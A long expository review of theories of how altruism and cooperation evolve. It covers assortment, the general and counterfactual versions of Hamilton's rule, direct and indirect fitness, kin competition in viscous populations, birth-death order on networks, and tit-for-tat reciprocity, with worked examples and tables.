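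The assortment account doesn't explain why assortment occurs, as Fletcher and Doebeli concede. They attribute this omission to the account's generality and call finding the biological mechanisms "the real problem of altruism". For example, saying that vampire bats with a tendency to share blood receive more of it than bats without that tendency hardly explains why they share. An explanation would have to describe who roosts with whom, or what bats remember about one another. *Assortment in Space and Time* offers a way to organise such explanations, according to whether assortment arises passively or through what individuals do, and whether it arises in space or over time.

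The arithmetic also depends on how one separates an individual's own act from the acts of others. Fletcher and Doebeli count the help that tit-for-tat elicits as part of the interaction environment, since the partner provides it. If an act is instead credited with all its later consequences, that help counts toward the act of the player who elicited it. Helping then brings the helper a net gain, and the argument from addition no longer applies. Synergy creates a similar difficulty, because neither player's act alone produces the surplus from joint cooperation.

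Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, argues that one can always divide a total effect into component causes in more than one way, and that different divisions suit different purposes. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, draws a related distinction between kin selection, a process, and inclusive fitness, one way of accounting for it. Fletcher and Doebeli argue similarly against their opponents that one can count a benefit either when it leaves the helper or when it reaches the recipient, and that both methods predict the same outcome as long as no benefit is counted twice. They acknowledge that their own division of the payoff is also an accounting method.

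They nevertheless gave assortment priority. Piter Bijma and Duur Aanen published a comment on the 2009 paper. The title of the 2010 reply, listed on Fletcher's *Research* page, calls assortment "a more fundamental explanation" than inclusive fitness or multilevel selection. The enzyme example and partnerships between species support this claim if "more fundamental" means that the account applies to more cases. But if it means that the account comes closer to the causes of cooperation, agreement between the accounting methods gives no reason to prefer this one.

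Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, thinks the disagreement extends to what altruism is. He thinks Fletcher and Doebeli's approach implies a new concept of altruism, which counts cooperative behaviour as altruistic whenever it needs positive assortment between altruists to evolve. This concept includes reciprocity and weak altruism as genuine altruism, and Rosas defends it against inclusive fitness theorists. But it makes "altruism requires assortment" true by definition, so that claim can no longer support the assortment account.

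Whether weak altruism meets the definition depends on a detail of the bookkeeping. It can spread in random groups, where counting companions gives no assortment. Fletcher and Doebeli also write their condition in the form of Hamilton's rule, with

r = (e_C + 1)/N − e_D/N.

The added 1 counts the cooperator as a recipient of its own help. In random groups r is then 1/N, and weak altruism seems to need positive assortment after all. The outcome is the same either way, so the dispute about whether weak altruism depends on assortment is at least partly about whether helping oneself counts toward assortment.

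Rosas's other proposal, which has more biological content, is that traits of the individual altruists control assortment and evolve alongside altruism. Fletcher and Doebeli prefer to treat the interaction environment as a product of population structure, which individuals generally don't control. Rosas's view fits tit-for-tat well, because a player's own strategy determines how much help it gets from another tit-for-tat player. It works much less well for a bacterium that stays near its relatives only because it can't move far.

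### Many correct versions of Hamilton's rule

Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish three versions of Hamilton's rule: a special version with restrictive assumptions, an approximate version for weak selection, and a general version that is always true. The general version always holds because of how it defines b and c. They come from fitting a linear equation to individuals' fitness, which shows how fitness varies with an individual's own helping (c) and with its partner's (b). Queller proposed this approach in 1992. His 1985 rule had instead added a term for payoffs that aren't additive.

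van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, shows that both approaches yield correct equations, as do many others. He derives a version of the Price equation for every statistical model of fitness that includes at least a constant and a linear effect of the gene. Each version gives exactly the right change in the gene's average frequency, including versions based on a badly chosen model.

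He demonstrates this with simulated data on a non-social trait. The simulation has 2,500 parents at each of eleven values of a genetic score p, from 0 to 1, and a parent's expected number of offspring is 1 + p². A straight line fitted to the data has a slope of 0.984, although the true relationship has no linear term. The resulting equation still gives the exact evolutionary change. A fitted curve with both a linear and a squared term has coefficients of 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1, so this second equation, unlike the first, describes how the score affects fitness.

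The same applies to rules for helping. Van Veelen says all of them are correct, but "none of them is generally meaningful". He recommends choosing the version whose statistical model fits the system, and checking that the costs and benefits it treats as constant stay constant when the population's composition changes. This is better than choosing a rule merely because it always holds, but it doesn't settle every dispute about assortment. In the ten-round game, the method that counts acts of help and the method that uses a synergy bonus both have constant coefficients, so both pass the test.

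In his published response to the paper's reviewers, van Veelen criticises twelve empirical studies that set out to test Hamilton's rule. He says they wrongly assume that data could violate the rule when regression defines its costs and benefits. He says researchers should instead ask which version of the rule applies to which behaviour in which species.

The rule can fail if c is defined as what the helper would lose, and b as what its partner would gain, if the helper switched from defecting to cooperating. van Veelen, in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), calls this the counterfactual method. In one of his examples, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and when the types meet the cooperator earns 1.9 and the defector 4.9. In a population of defectors, a cooperator therefore gives up 0.1 and provides its partner with 2.9. If a few cooperators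 appear and meet one another in 5 per cent of their encounters, the rule predicts that they will spread, because 0.05 × 2.9 is more than 0.1. But they earn 1.955 on average against the defectors' 2, so they decline. The prediction fails because a partner's cooperation is worth 2.9 to a defector but only 1.1 to a cooperator. Cooperators can invade only if r exceeds 1/11.

Populations with the same r can also differ in whether cooperation produces any benefit. Suppose a group produces a benefit only if it contains at least three cooperators. In one population, every cooperator has exactly one cooperating companion. In another, half the cooperators have two and the rest have none. Cooperators average one cooperating companion in both populations, but only the second population produces any benefit.

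These failures affect the causal interpretation of assortment. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, Okasha and Martens (2016) calculated the cost of a social action that a hypothetical experiment would measure, and found that it differed from the cost given by regression. They explore whether R. A. Fisher's concept of the average effect of a gene substitution could restore a causal meaning to the rule. Without this or a similar repair, the general rule can correctly predict which gene will spread but still give the wrong figure for what an individual loses by helping.

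## Direct and indirect fitness benefits: a rival classification

Fletcher and Doebeli divide the effects of helping according to who acts, the individual itself or the others around it. West and colleagues proposed in 2007 to divide them according to who reproduces. In their scheme, selection favours helping either because it increases the helper's own lifetime number of offspring (a direct fitness benefit) or because it increases the reproduction of others that carry the same genes, usually relatives (an indirect fitness benefit). They call help with a direct benefit mutually beneficial and reserve "altruism" for help that lowers the helper's own lifetime reproduction. Only indirect benefits can explain altruism in this sense.

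Both headings have subdivisions. A direct benefit may need no enforcement, as when a helper gets a share of what it produces, or it may depend on others rewarding helpers and punishing cheats. Indirect benefits arise if animals don't move far and so have relatives as neighbours, or if they recognise their kin and favour them. In principle, a gene could also make its carriers both recognisable and helpful to one another. Nowak's five mechanisms fit into the scheme as follows:

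| Mechanism | Benefit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct reciprocity** | Direct | The partner returns the help |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | Direct | Others help those with a good reputation |
| **Kin selection** | Indirect | Relatives tend to carry the helper's genes |
| **Network reciprocity** | Indirect | Offspring settle beside their parents, so neighbours are often relatives |
| **Group selection** | Mostly indirect | Offspring stay in their parent's group, so its members are often relatives |

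Nowak would object to the last two rows, since he counts networks and groups as separate mechanisms. Group selection also doesn't fit entirely under one heading. In a model that David Sloan Wilson published in 1977, groups form at random, so their members are no more closely related than strangers. Helping evolves in this model only as far as the helper gains more from its own share of the benefit than it loses by helping, so the benefit is direct.

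### Four conditions from one model

Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, derived a similar classification from a single model. An individual gives up c to produce a benefit b, keeps a fraction f of it, and gives the rest to its partner. The two meet again with probability w, and each then helps in proportion to the help it got last time. That proportion is m × s, where m is the accuracy of the individual's memory and s is how strongly it responds. The partner is a relative with probability x and otherwise a random member of the population.

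Lehmann and Keller then isolate each way in which helping can spread by setting the others to zero:

| What makes helping pay | Condition | With b = 4 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **The helper keeps part of the benefit** | fb > c | f above 1/4 |
| **Repeated interaction with information about the partner** | wmsb > c | w × m × s above 1/4 |
| **Preferential interaction with relatives** | xrb > c | x × r above 1/4 |
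| **A link between the helping gene and a recognisable trait** | ab > c | a above 1/4 |

For full siblings, whose relatedness r is 1/2, x must exceed 1/2. In the last row, a is the probability that a carrier of the helping gene correctly identifies another carrier and interacts with it.

The condition for repeated interaction comes from following one extra unit of help through time. The helper loses c at once. If there is another round, the partner returns m × s units, so the helper can expect to gain wmsb. The two keep responding to each other, and each later pair of rounds repeats the same comparison between cost and return on a smaller scale, so the total is positive whenever wmsb is greater than c. With perfect memory and a full response, this becomes Nowak's rule wb > c. For indirect reciprocity, the probability of knowing the partner's reputation replaces m. Lehmann and Keller therefore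 think the two kinds of reciprocity differ in their source of information but not in the type of selection.

The condition about a recognisable trait covers the green beard models that Nowak left off his list. Lehmann and Keller treat these as a special case of help between relatives, in which the individuals are related at the helping gene but not necessarily elsewhere in the genome. At first they called such systems inherently unstable, because an individual with the trait but without the helping gene receives help without giving any. After two commentators objected, Lehmann and Keller accepted that limited movement can keep the trait and the gene together, which stabilises the system.

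Punishment isn't one of the four conditions. It changes the ratio of costs to benefits by making defection more costly, but punishing is also costly, so Lehmann and Keller argue that it can persist only if one of the four conditions holds. Nowak excluded punishment from his list for much the same reason. West and colleagues do include it in their scheme, as a way of enforcing direct benefits.

Lehmann and Keller sorted 38 influential or original models into these categories and found that each belonged to at least one. Several belonged to two or three, and Lehmann and Keller admit that it can be hard to tell how much each cause contributes.

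### The period over which costs count

Whether an act has a direct benefit depends on how long one follows its consequences. Take the opening move in a ten-round game between two tit-for-tat players, again with b = 4 and c = 1. Suppose one of them could withhold help in the first round only, and both then copied each other as usual. They would take turns helping for the rest of the game. The player's total would be:

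| Payoffs counted over | If it opens with help | If it withholds help once | Effect of the opening act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One round** | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| **Two rounds** | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| **Ten rounds** | 30 | 15 | +15 |

The opening act is altruistic if we count only payoffs from the first round, but mutually beneficial if we include any later round. Similarly, a bird that helps at another pair's nest may lose a breeding season but have more offspring over its lifetime if helping improves its chances of inheriting the territory.

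Even under lifetime accounting, whether an opening act of help counts as altruistic depends on how common tit-for-tat is. Opening with help lowers the actor's lifetime payoff by 1 if the partner always defects and raises it by 15 if the partner plays tit-for-tat. If a share p of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the average effect is 15p − (1 − p), or 16p − 1. The act is therefore altruistic when fewer than one partner in sixteen plays tit-for-tat, and mutually beneficial when more do. This threshold differs from the earlier one in twenty-seven because only the first move changes here, not the whole strategy. Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020), in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery*, point out more generally that lifetime costs almost never equal the costs in the payoff table, except in a population where individuals meet at random and only once.

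The two accounts classify reciprocity differently because they attribute returned help to different sources. Under the direct-benefit classification, the help that an act elicits counts as an effect of that act, whereas Fletcher and Doebeli assign it to the interaction environment.

### The dispute over weak and strong altruism

Lehmann and Keller counted fourteen of the fifteen commentaries published with their article as generally supportive. Grafen, in *Various remarks on Lehmann and Keller's article*, called its fundamental message "absolutely right" and complained that a large literature had failed to grasp Hamilton's original classification. Only Fletcher and Doebeli fundamentally disagreed, arguing that the classification obscured the role of assortment and that the line between weak and strong altruism was not fundamental.

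Lehmann and Keller, in *Synergy, partner choice and frequency dependence*, found the complaint about assortment perplexing. Three of their four conditions already depend on a positive association between individuals, in genes or behaviour. In the fourth, the helper keeps part of the benefit, and if its share exceeds its cost, it gains by helping even when its partners are random. The two sides therefore largely agree about where assortment is needed, and differ mainly about whether the fourth condition is a separate kind of case.

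Lehmann and Keller insist on distinguishing altruism from helping that raises the helper's own reproduction. They think "weak altruism" is a bad name for such helping, and they note that most researchers since Darwin have treated the two as different. Majority opinion is a weak argument, however, and Fletcher and Doebeli describe a case that seems to count against Lehmann and Keller. In that case, each group of five has one contributor (b = 10, c = 1), and weak altruism declines.

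Hamilton's rule can account for this case if r is allowed to be negative. A contributor's companions never carry its gene, but one fifth of the population does, so its relatedness to them is (0 − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5), or −1/4. Contributing brings it a net gain of 1 and gives its four companions 8 in total. The sum is 1 + 8 × (−1/4) = −1, which equals the contributors' payoff of 1 minus the defectors' payoff of 2. So a direct benefit doesn't guarantee that helping will spread if something keeps helpers apart. But the distinction still matters, because it predicts that strong altruism would disappear and weak altruism would spread if an experimenter shuffled the groups at random in every generation, as Fletcher and Doebeli themselves agree.

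Fletcher and Doebeli also object that direct and indirect fitness are two ways of counting the same benefits. Suppose that helpers in the donation game help only their full siblings. Counted from the giver's side, a helper loses 1 and gives 4 to a sibling with a relatedness of 1/2, for a net effect of 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1. The benefit can also be counted from the recipient's side. Carriers of the helping gene are more likely than others to have a sibling that helps, so they receive 2 more on average and lose 1 by helping, again a net effect of 1.

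In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish the inclusive fitness approach, which treats relatives as an indirect means of reproduction, from the neighbour-modulated fitness approach, which treats relatedness as a reason why altruists tend to meet other altruists. Hamilton described both in 1964, and they usually give identical results. Lehmann and Keller also accept that the two are interchangeable.

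Fletcher and Doebeli reject West and colleagues' claim that altruism evolves through indirect benefits. They argue that direct fitness benefits must explain even strong altruism, because its carriers have to end up with more offspring than non-carriers. But the two sides define "direct" differently. West and colleagues mean the effect of an individual's own act on its own reproduction, while Fletcher and Doebeli mean all of an individual's reproduction, including offspring it has because others helped it. Fletcher and Doebeli's objection shows that indirect benefits are not an extra force alongside assortment. It doesn't remove the distinction between weak and strong altruism, since their own division of the payoff lists the effect of an individual's own act separately.

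One disagreement is about what causes altruism to evolve, not just about terminology and accounting. Fletcher and Doebeli cited Fletcher and Zwick's 2004 model as a case of altruism evolving between non-relatives. In this model, groups form at random but stay together for several generations before dispersing. Lehmann and Keller replied that groups soon include descendants of the same parents, who then benefit from one another's help. They showed mathematically that helping can't evolve in the model without interactions between kin. Removing the proposed cause and checking whether the effect disappears gives better evidence about causes than a successful calculation would.

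### A survey of published models

Fourteen years later, Kay and colleagues checked whether published models of altruism had found any alternative to relatedness. They took the first 100 Google Scholar results for "evolution of cooperation" and the first 100 for "evolution of altruism". Of the 195 distinct papers, 119 contained a formal evolutionary model. Altruism, meaning help that leaves the helper with a net lifetime loss, could evolve in 89 of these. In another 28, only mutually beneficial help evolved, and the remaining two gave too little information to tell.

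Of the 89 papers, 46 explained altruism by relatedness and 43 claimed some other mechanism. Seventeen of the 43, including Traulsen and Nowak's paper modelling group selection, denied that relatedness played a role. The other 26, including the paper on a network model by Ohtsuki and colleagues, hardly mentioned it. Kay and colleagues found that interacting individuals were related in all 43. They found the same in Nowak's ten most prominent papers on spatial selection, which they searched for separately.

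Much of the work was translating vocabulary. In one network model, a player tries to impose its strategy on a neighbour and is more likely to succeed if it has a higher payoff. In biological terms, individuals die at random and the offspring of their most fertile neighbours tend to replace them. Those offspring are clones of their parents and live next to them, so individuals often play with close relatives. Kay and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who imitate one another, and speak of "cultural relatedness" between those who have copied the same strategy.

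The survey was qualitative. Kay and colleagues read each model's assumptions about reproduction, movement and interaction, and judged from these whether helping would be costly over a lifetime and whether partners would be related. They didn't calculate how much relatedness contributed in each model, although earlier mathematical papers had shown that altruism would not evolve without relatedness in some of these models. The search also favoured older and frequently cited papers.

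The score of 43 out of 43 follows partly from the definitions. Kay and colleagues define relatedness as how much more likely than average recipients are to carry the helper's variant of the gene or cultural trait. Most of the models have only two variants, one that causes helping and one that doesn't, so all help comes from carriers of the helping variant. The assortment of help that altruism always needs is then the same as relatedness so defined. This doesn't follow for Fletcher and Doebeli's bacteria, because they have two different genes for helping.

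The definitions don't determine where the relatedness comes from, but in all 43 papers surveyed it arose because individuals reproduced and interacted locally, so partners often shared recent ancestors or had copied the same source. None relied on an experimenter matching helpers across different genes, or on anything comparable in nature. The result applies only to help that reduces the helper's lifetime number of offspring. It isn't evidence against reciprocity between unrelated partners, which can increase the reproduction of both.

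## Kin, group and network structure: assortment through who is near whom

In kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection, cooperators can help everyone around them without recognising or remembering anyone. Defectors don't take over because a cooperator's neighbours tend to be cooperators too. Three common processes place similar individuals near each other.

Limited dispersal leaves helpers with relatives as neighbours. Hamilton called such populations viscous. Group splitting has a similar effect, since the members of a new group share recent ancestors. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups split so rarely that one type has usually taken over a group before it divides, so both halves are all cooperators or all defectors.

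Local imitation can cluster strategies without any births, because someone who copies a successful neighbour ends up next to a person with the same strategy. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, describe a model in which people copy both the strategy and the group memberships of those who do well, so imitators join the people they imitate. Clustering is greatest when people try new groups at an intermediate rate. If they rarely do so, everyone ends up in the same groups, and if they do so constantly, memberships don't last long enough for clusters to form.

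### One formula for three structures

One can write all three of Nowak's structural thresholds as b/c > 1/r:

| Structure | r | Example | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Help among relatives** | Genetic relatedness | Full siblings: r = 1/2 | 2 |
| **Fixed network** | 1/k | Three neighbours: r = 1/3 | 3 |
| **Groups that split** | m/(m + n) | 20 groups of 10: r = 2/3 | 1.5 |

Ohtsuki and colleagues noticed the likeness between their network rule and Hamilton's, and called the number of neighbours an inverse measure of "social relatedness".

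This rewriting is only algebra, however, and r isn't always the assortment an observer would count. It is for relatives, at least in Grafen's derivation. For a network in which each individual has k neighbours, Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that the probability that a neighbour is a cooperator is higher for cooperators than for defectors by 1/(k − 1). With three neighbours this difference is 1/2, so under Skyrms's condition cooperation would spread when b/c is more than 2, but the actual threshold is 3. In the group model, most groups contain only one type at any time, so cooperators usually meet only cooperators. The figure of 2/3 combines this stage with an earlier one, in which the first cooperators have to take over a group of defectors.

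### One mechanism or three

Lehmann and Keller sort models by whether selection favours helping through direct or indirect fitness benefits. Unconditional helping on a grid or network has only indirect benefits, so they class models of it as kin selection, including one that Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. They stress that kin selection doesn't require individuals to recognise their relatives.

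Nowak and colleagues treat a mechanism as the process that produces assortment. They call it "spatial selection" when cooperators prevail by clustering in physical space, on networks or in shared group memberships. In group selection, groups also compete with one another. Kin selection, in their account, involves behaviour that depends on recognising kin. They add that spatial and group selection can also work when strategies spread by imitation, without genetic reproduction.

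This definition of kin selection is unusually narrow, since Hamilton had already proposed in 1964 that slow movement would cluster helping genes. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, defines kin selection as natural selection in which correlated interaction between genetic relatives affects the direction of change. His definition covers viscous populations whether or not individuals recognise their kin. But Birch also supports Nowak's main point, because he thinks a causal explanation has to identify what makes relatedness positive, not just report that it is. The source might be limited dispersal, recognition of kin or a shared preference for a habitat, and it can affect whether helping is stable.

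Experiments could support both Lehmann and Keller's broad class and Nowak's finer divisions. Moving individuals to random places in every generation would remove the cooperators' advantage in kin, group and network structures, which is a reason to classify the three together. Preventing groups from replacing one another would end cooperation in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but the same test can't be applied to a fixed network because it has no groups, which is a reason to separate them. The two classifications are therefore compatible, as long as "kin selection" doesn't have to mean that individuals recognize their kin.

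Both sides also need to explain why the same degree of clustering can favour cooperation in one population and not in another.

### When neighbours compete

In 1992, David Sloan Wilson and two colleagues simulated breeding females on a grid whose offspring could settle nearby. They found that altruism did no better than in a fully mixed population, however little the offspring moved. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, explained why. (This is P. D. Taylor, not the co-author of *Transforming the Dilemma*.)

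Taylor's simplest model has asexual females living on patches, each with room for N breeders. Every generation goes through four steps:

1. Each altruist pays c to produce a total benefit b, which all the females on her patch share equally, including herself. Both amounts are numbers of offspring, and both are small compared with the number a female has anyway.
2. The females give birth to many offspring and die.
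3. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one.
4. The offspring now on each patch, both natives and immigrants, compete for its N breeding places.

Take patches of five and let 90 per cent of offspring stay. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/5, and their relatedness is then 1. Otherwise they have different mothers, who were both born on the patch with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In that case the mothers are as closely related as any two offspring born on one patch. If ρ stands for that relatedness,

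ρ = 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.81 × ρ,

which gives ρ = 0.57. Two breeding females on the same patch have a relatedness of 0.81 × 0.57, or 0.46.

Partners are therefore strongly assorted. With b = 4 and c = 1, an altruist gets back 0.8 of the 1 she gives up, so her act is strongly altruistic. Fletcher and Doebeli's condition requires her to have 0.25 more altruistic companions than a non-altruist has, and she has 4 × 0.46, or about 1.8, more. Altruists give birth to more offspring than non-altruists on average, so one would expect altruism to spread.

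It declines because of the competition in the fourth step. Suppose an altruist's help gives another female on her patch one extra daughter, whose relatedness to the altruist is 0.46. If the daughter leaves the patch, she displaces only strangers. But with probability 0.9 she stays and takes a place that another offspring would have had. That offspring was born on the patch with probability 0.9, in which case its relatedness to the altruist is 0.57. The altruist's expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.57, or 0.46, which exactly cancels her gain.

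The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers, because the gain and the loss both equal s²ρ at every rate of dispersal. Only the effect of the altruist's act on her own offspring is left, and her total gain works out as

(b/N − c) × (1 − s²ρ).

The second factor is always positive, so altruism spreads only if b/N > c, just as it would if females were assigned to patches at random. When offspring move less, altruists have more altruists around them, but each extra offspring also displaces closer relatives. Here 0.8 is less than 1, so altruism declines at any rate of dispersal.

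According to another paper by Taylor (1992), Hamilton mentioned this problem in 1964 and credited the original observation to J. B. S. Haldane's 1924 work on competition between siblings.

The timing of help can prevent the cancellation. If offspring help one another just before they disperse, their average relatedness is 0.57, but they compete after immigrants have arrived, when each extra offspring costs the helper only 0.46. Taylor found that the condition for helping to spread is still b/N > c, where N is the number of breeding females. With five females and ten offspring each, fifty offspring share the benefit. If b = 10 and c = 1, a helper gets back only 0.2, but helping spreads because 10/5 is greater than 1. The offspring disperse as often as before, so the outcome depends on when they help as well as on how much the population mixes.

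The exact cancellation also requires that help can't increase the number of breeding places on a patch. In later models, altruism could evolve when empty sites gave a successful neighbourhood room to expand, or when adults survived from one generation to the next. So Taylor's result does not show that limited dispersal never favours altruism.

### Births first or deaths first

A similar cancellation on networks depends on the order of births and deaths. The simplest network is a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. The descendants of a single cooperator then always form one unbroken row. With b = 4 and c = 1, the payoffs near either end of the row are:

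| Position | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Cooperator inside the row** | 6 |
| **Cooperator at the end of the row** | 2 |
| **Defector next to the row** | 4 |
| **Defector further away** | 0 |

Suppose a random individual dies first and its two neighbours then compete for the empty place, with the higher payoff giving the better chance. If the defector next to the row of cooperators dies, the competitors are the cooperator at the end of the row, with a payoff of 2, and a defector further away, with 0. If the cooperator at the end dies, the competitors are a cooperator inside the row, with 6, and the defector next to the row, with 4. The cooperator's payoff is higher by b − 2c in both cases, so the row tends to grow if b/c is more than 2.

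Now suppose birth comes first. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen neighbour. Cooperators inside the row have the most offspring, but these can only replace other cooperators. The row changes length only when one of the two individuals at the boundary reproduces across it, and there the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 2, so the row tends to shrink. Increasing b wouldn't help, because both individuals at the boundary have exactly one cooperating neighbour and the cooperator would still earn 2c less.

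Ohtsuki and colleagues extend this reasoning to networks in which each individual has k neighbours. When deaths come first, a cooperator and a defector compete as neighbours of the same empty place. Apart from that place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It therefore receives b more but loses ck by helping its k neighbours, so selection favours cooperation when b/c > k. When births come first, the cooperator and defector are neighbours of each other. The cooperator again has on average one more cooperating neighbour among the others, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour, so they receive equal help. Only the cooperator loses by giving help, so selection never favours cooperation.

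They also studied a third procedure, imitation, in which a randomly chosen individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities that depend on its own and its neighbours' payoffs. The threshold is then k + 2. If each individual has three neighbours and the benefit is four times the cost, cooperation is favoured when deaths come first, but not when births come first or under imitation.

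Nowak and colleagues summarise the effect of population structure in a coefficient, σ, which measures how much payoffs between players of the same strategy count relative to payoffs between players of different strategies. It equals 1 in a large well-mixed population, and also on a regular network, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, if births come before deaths. They present the network case as one without positive assortment. But a calculation Nowak published with Ohtsuki shows that neighbours are just as alike as when deaths come first, though the likeness no longer gives cooperators an advantage. Changing only the order of births and deaths could reverse the outcome while leaving the clusters in place, so the assortment of partners can't be the whole cause.

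### Who loses a place

In both cases, cooperators must not only meet other cooperators but also help individuals who are more likely to share their strategy than those who lose places as a result. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) makes this precise, concluding that Hamilton's rule still gives the right condition if one measures relatedness against the local competitors.

The table below applies this to Taylor's patches of five and to a network with three neighbours. On the network, Ohtsuki and colleagues' approximation gives a relatedness of 1/2 between neighbours and 1/4 between individuals two steps apart. If births come first, a helped neighbour's extra offspring replaces the helper itself one time in three and otherwise someone two steps from the helper. The replaced individual's average relatedness to the helper is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. If deaths come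 first, the individuals competing with the neighbour for an empty place are further from the helper on average, and their average relatedness to the helper is 1/3.

| | Relatedness to those helped | Relatedness to those displaced | r measured against competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patches, adults help** | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| **Patches, offspring help before dispersing** | 0.57 | 0.46 | 1/5 |
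| **Network, births first** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Network, deaths first** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last column is the difference between the first two, divided by the net value to the helper of having one offspring. That offspring would displace relatives too, so its net value is 1 − 0.46 on the patches and 1 − 1/2 on the network. The results match the thresholds of b/c > 5 for offspring that help before dispersing and b/c > 3 on the network when deaths come first. When r is 0, the help that neighbours receive does not affect whether helping spreads.

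In models of population structure, the rules for dispersal and replacement determine relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, before anyone checks whether cooperation spreads. Grafen and Archetti (2008) give formulae for calculating r from dispersal in populations of constant size where all individuals are equivalent. Nowak and colleagues object that r has become an undefined quantity that theorists can adjust to fit any case, but that criticism doesn't apply to these models.

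Another approach is to correct b and c instead of r. Rousset and Lion, in *Much ado about nothing*, insist that the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule must include every effect on the number of descendants over a full life cycle, rather than the payoffs of the game. By that standard, Fletcher and Doebeli's condition didn't fail on Taylor's patches. It seemed to fail because b and c counted offspring at birth, before they had competed for places. Altruists had more offspring at birth but fewer that went on to breed.

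## Repeated encounters: is reciprocity assortment or incentive?

Direct reciprocity doesn't need structures that place cooperators near each other. In the ten-round game, partners meet at random, so tit-for-tat players have tit-for-tat partners no more often than defectors do. Fletcher and Zwick use this game to argue that reciprocity still depends on the same requirement as help among relatives, because tit-for-tat players receive more help than defectors do. On the rival view, reciprocity works through incentives, and helping is in a player's interest because a player who stops helping soon stops receiving help.

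### An assortment coefficient that changes with frequency

Fletcher and Zwick apply Queller's rule to this game. With a share p of tit-for-tat players, b = 4 and c = 1, a tit-for-tat player receives on average 9p more acts of help than a defector and gives 9p + 1 more. The assortment coefficient is therefore

r = 9p/(1 + 9p),

and rb exceeds c above the familiar threshold of 1/27. If one instead calculates r from the partners' genes, it is zero, and Hamilton's rule wrongly predicts that tit-for-tat will always decline.

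Relatedness between full siblings is 1/2 whether helpers are rare or common. The r of tit-for-tat depends heavily on how many others play it:

| Share playing tit-for-tat | r | r × b |
|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| **1/27** | 0.25 | 1 |
| **10 per cent** | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| **50 per cent** | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| **Nearly everyone** | 0.90 | 3.6 |

The same reasoning works for encounters of any average length. If another round follows each round with probability w, two tit-for-tat players each give the other 1/(1 − w) acts of help on average. A defector gets only one act from a tit-for-tat partner. Since a share p of everyone's partners play tit-for-tat, carriers receive more help than defectors by

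p × [1/(1 − w) − 1] = pw/(1 − w).

Carriers give 1/(1 − w) acts to a tit-for-tat partner and one act to a defector, which averages 1 + pw/(1 − w). Defectors give nothing. Dividing the extra help received by the extra help given yields

r = pw/(1 − w + pw).

When nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, p is close to 1 and r is close to w, so rb > c becomes Nowak's rule wb > c. When tit-for-tat is rare, r is close to zero, even if encounters are fairly long. Tit-for-tat spreads only if

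p > c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)].

A single tit-for-tat mutant in a large population of defectors therefore loses, but a small cluster can succeed. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players meet one another in a fraction v of their encounters and meet defectors in the rest. They earn 30 when they meet one another and −1 when they meet a defector, while the defectors around them earn almost nothing, so they do better if 30v > 1 − v, or v > 1/31. Unconditional helpers would have to meet one another in more than a quarter of their encounters. Repetition thus greatly reduces the assortment that cooperation needs at the start, and once tit-for-tat is common, it can persist without clustering.

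Chance can also bring enough reciprocators together. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations without spatial structure, in which mutation keeps introducing random strategies. Even when the cost of helping was close to the benefit, strategies like tit-for-tat invaded defectors by forming what he calls "invasion clusters". With 1,000 individuals and strong selection, defection prevailed more often than cooperation if fewer than one in 10,000 strategy updates was a mutation. At mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the population cooperated nearly all the time. Reciprocity starts more easily in these simulations because encounters last indefinitely, and the share of reciprocators needed falls as w approaches 1.

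### Two correct accounts of one game

Fletcher and Zwick's other account of the ten-round game treats the whole encounter as a single interaction and replaces assortment with a synergy of 27. They imagine an observer who sees only the pairings and each player's number of offspring, and who would therefore have no reason to suspect that the players had responded to each other.

The payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, which made tit-for-tat famous, show how much depends on the unit of counting. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when the types meet the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Helping therefore costs 1, and it is worth 4 to a defector but only 3 to a cooperator, so joint cooperation has diminishing returns. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

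| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always-defect** | 14 | 10 |

If the effects of the two strategies added up, two tit-for-tat players would get 9 + 14 − 10 = 13 each. They get 30, so the synergy is 17. The same game therefore has negative synergy if one counts rounds and positive synergy if one counts encounters. Both methods predict that tit-for-tat spreads once more than one player in seventeen uses it.

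Whether assortment or synergy is responsible here depends on what we count as a single act, so the two aren't rival causes. But some causal questions don't depend on that choice. Suppose hunters earn the same four totals because two of them together can catch an animal that neither could catch alone. If an experimenter prevented partners from reacting to each other's earlier moves, tit-for-tat players would lose their advantage but the hunters would keep theirs. The round-by-round account is more informative about tit-for-tat because it includes these reactions, which the single-encounter account leaves out.

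### Partners from another species

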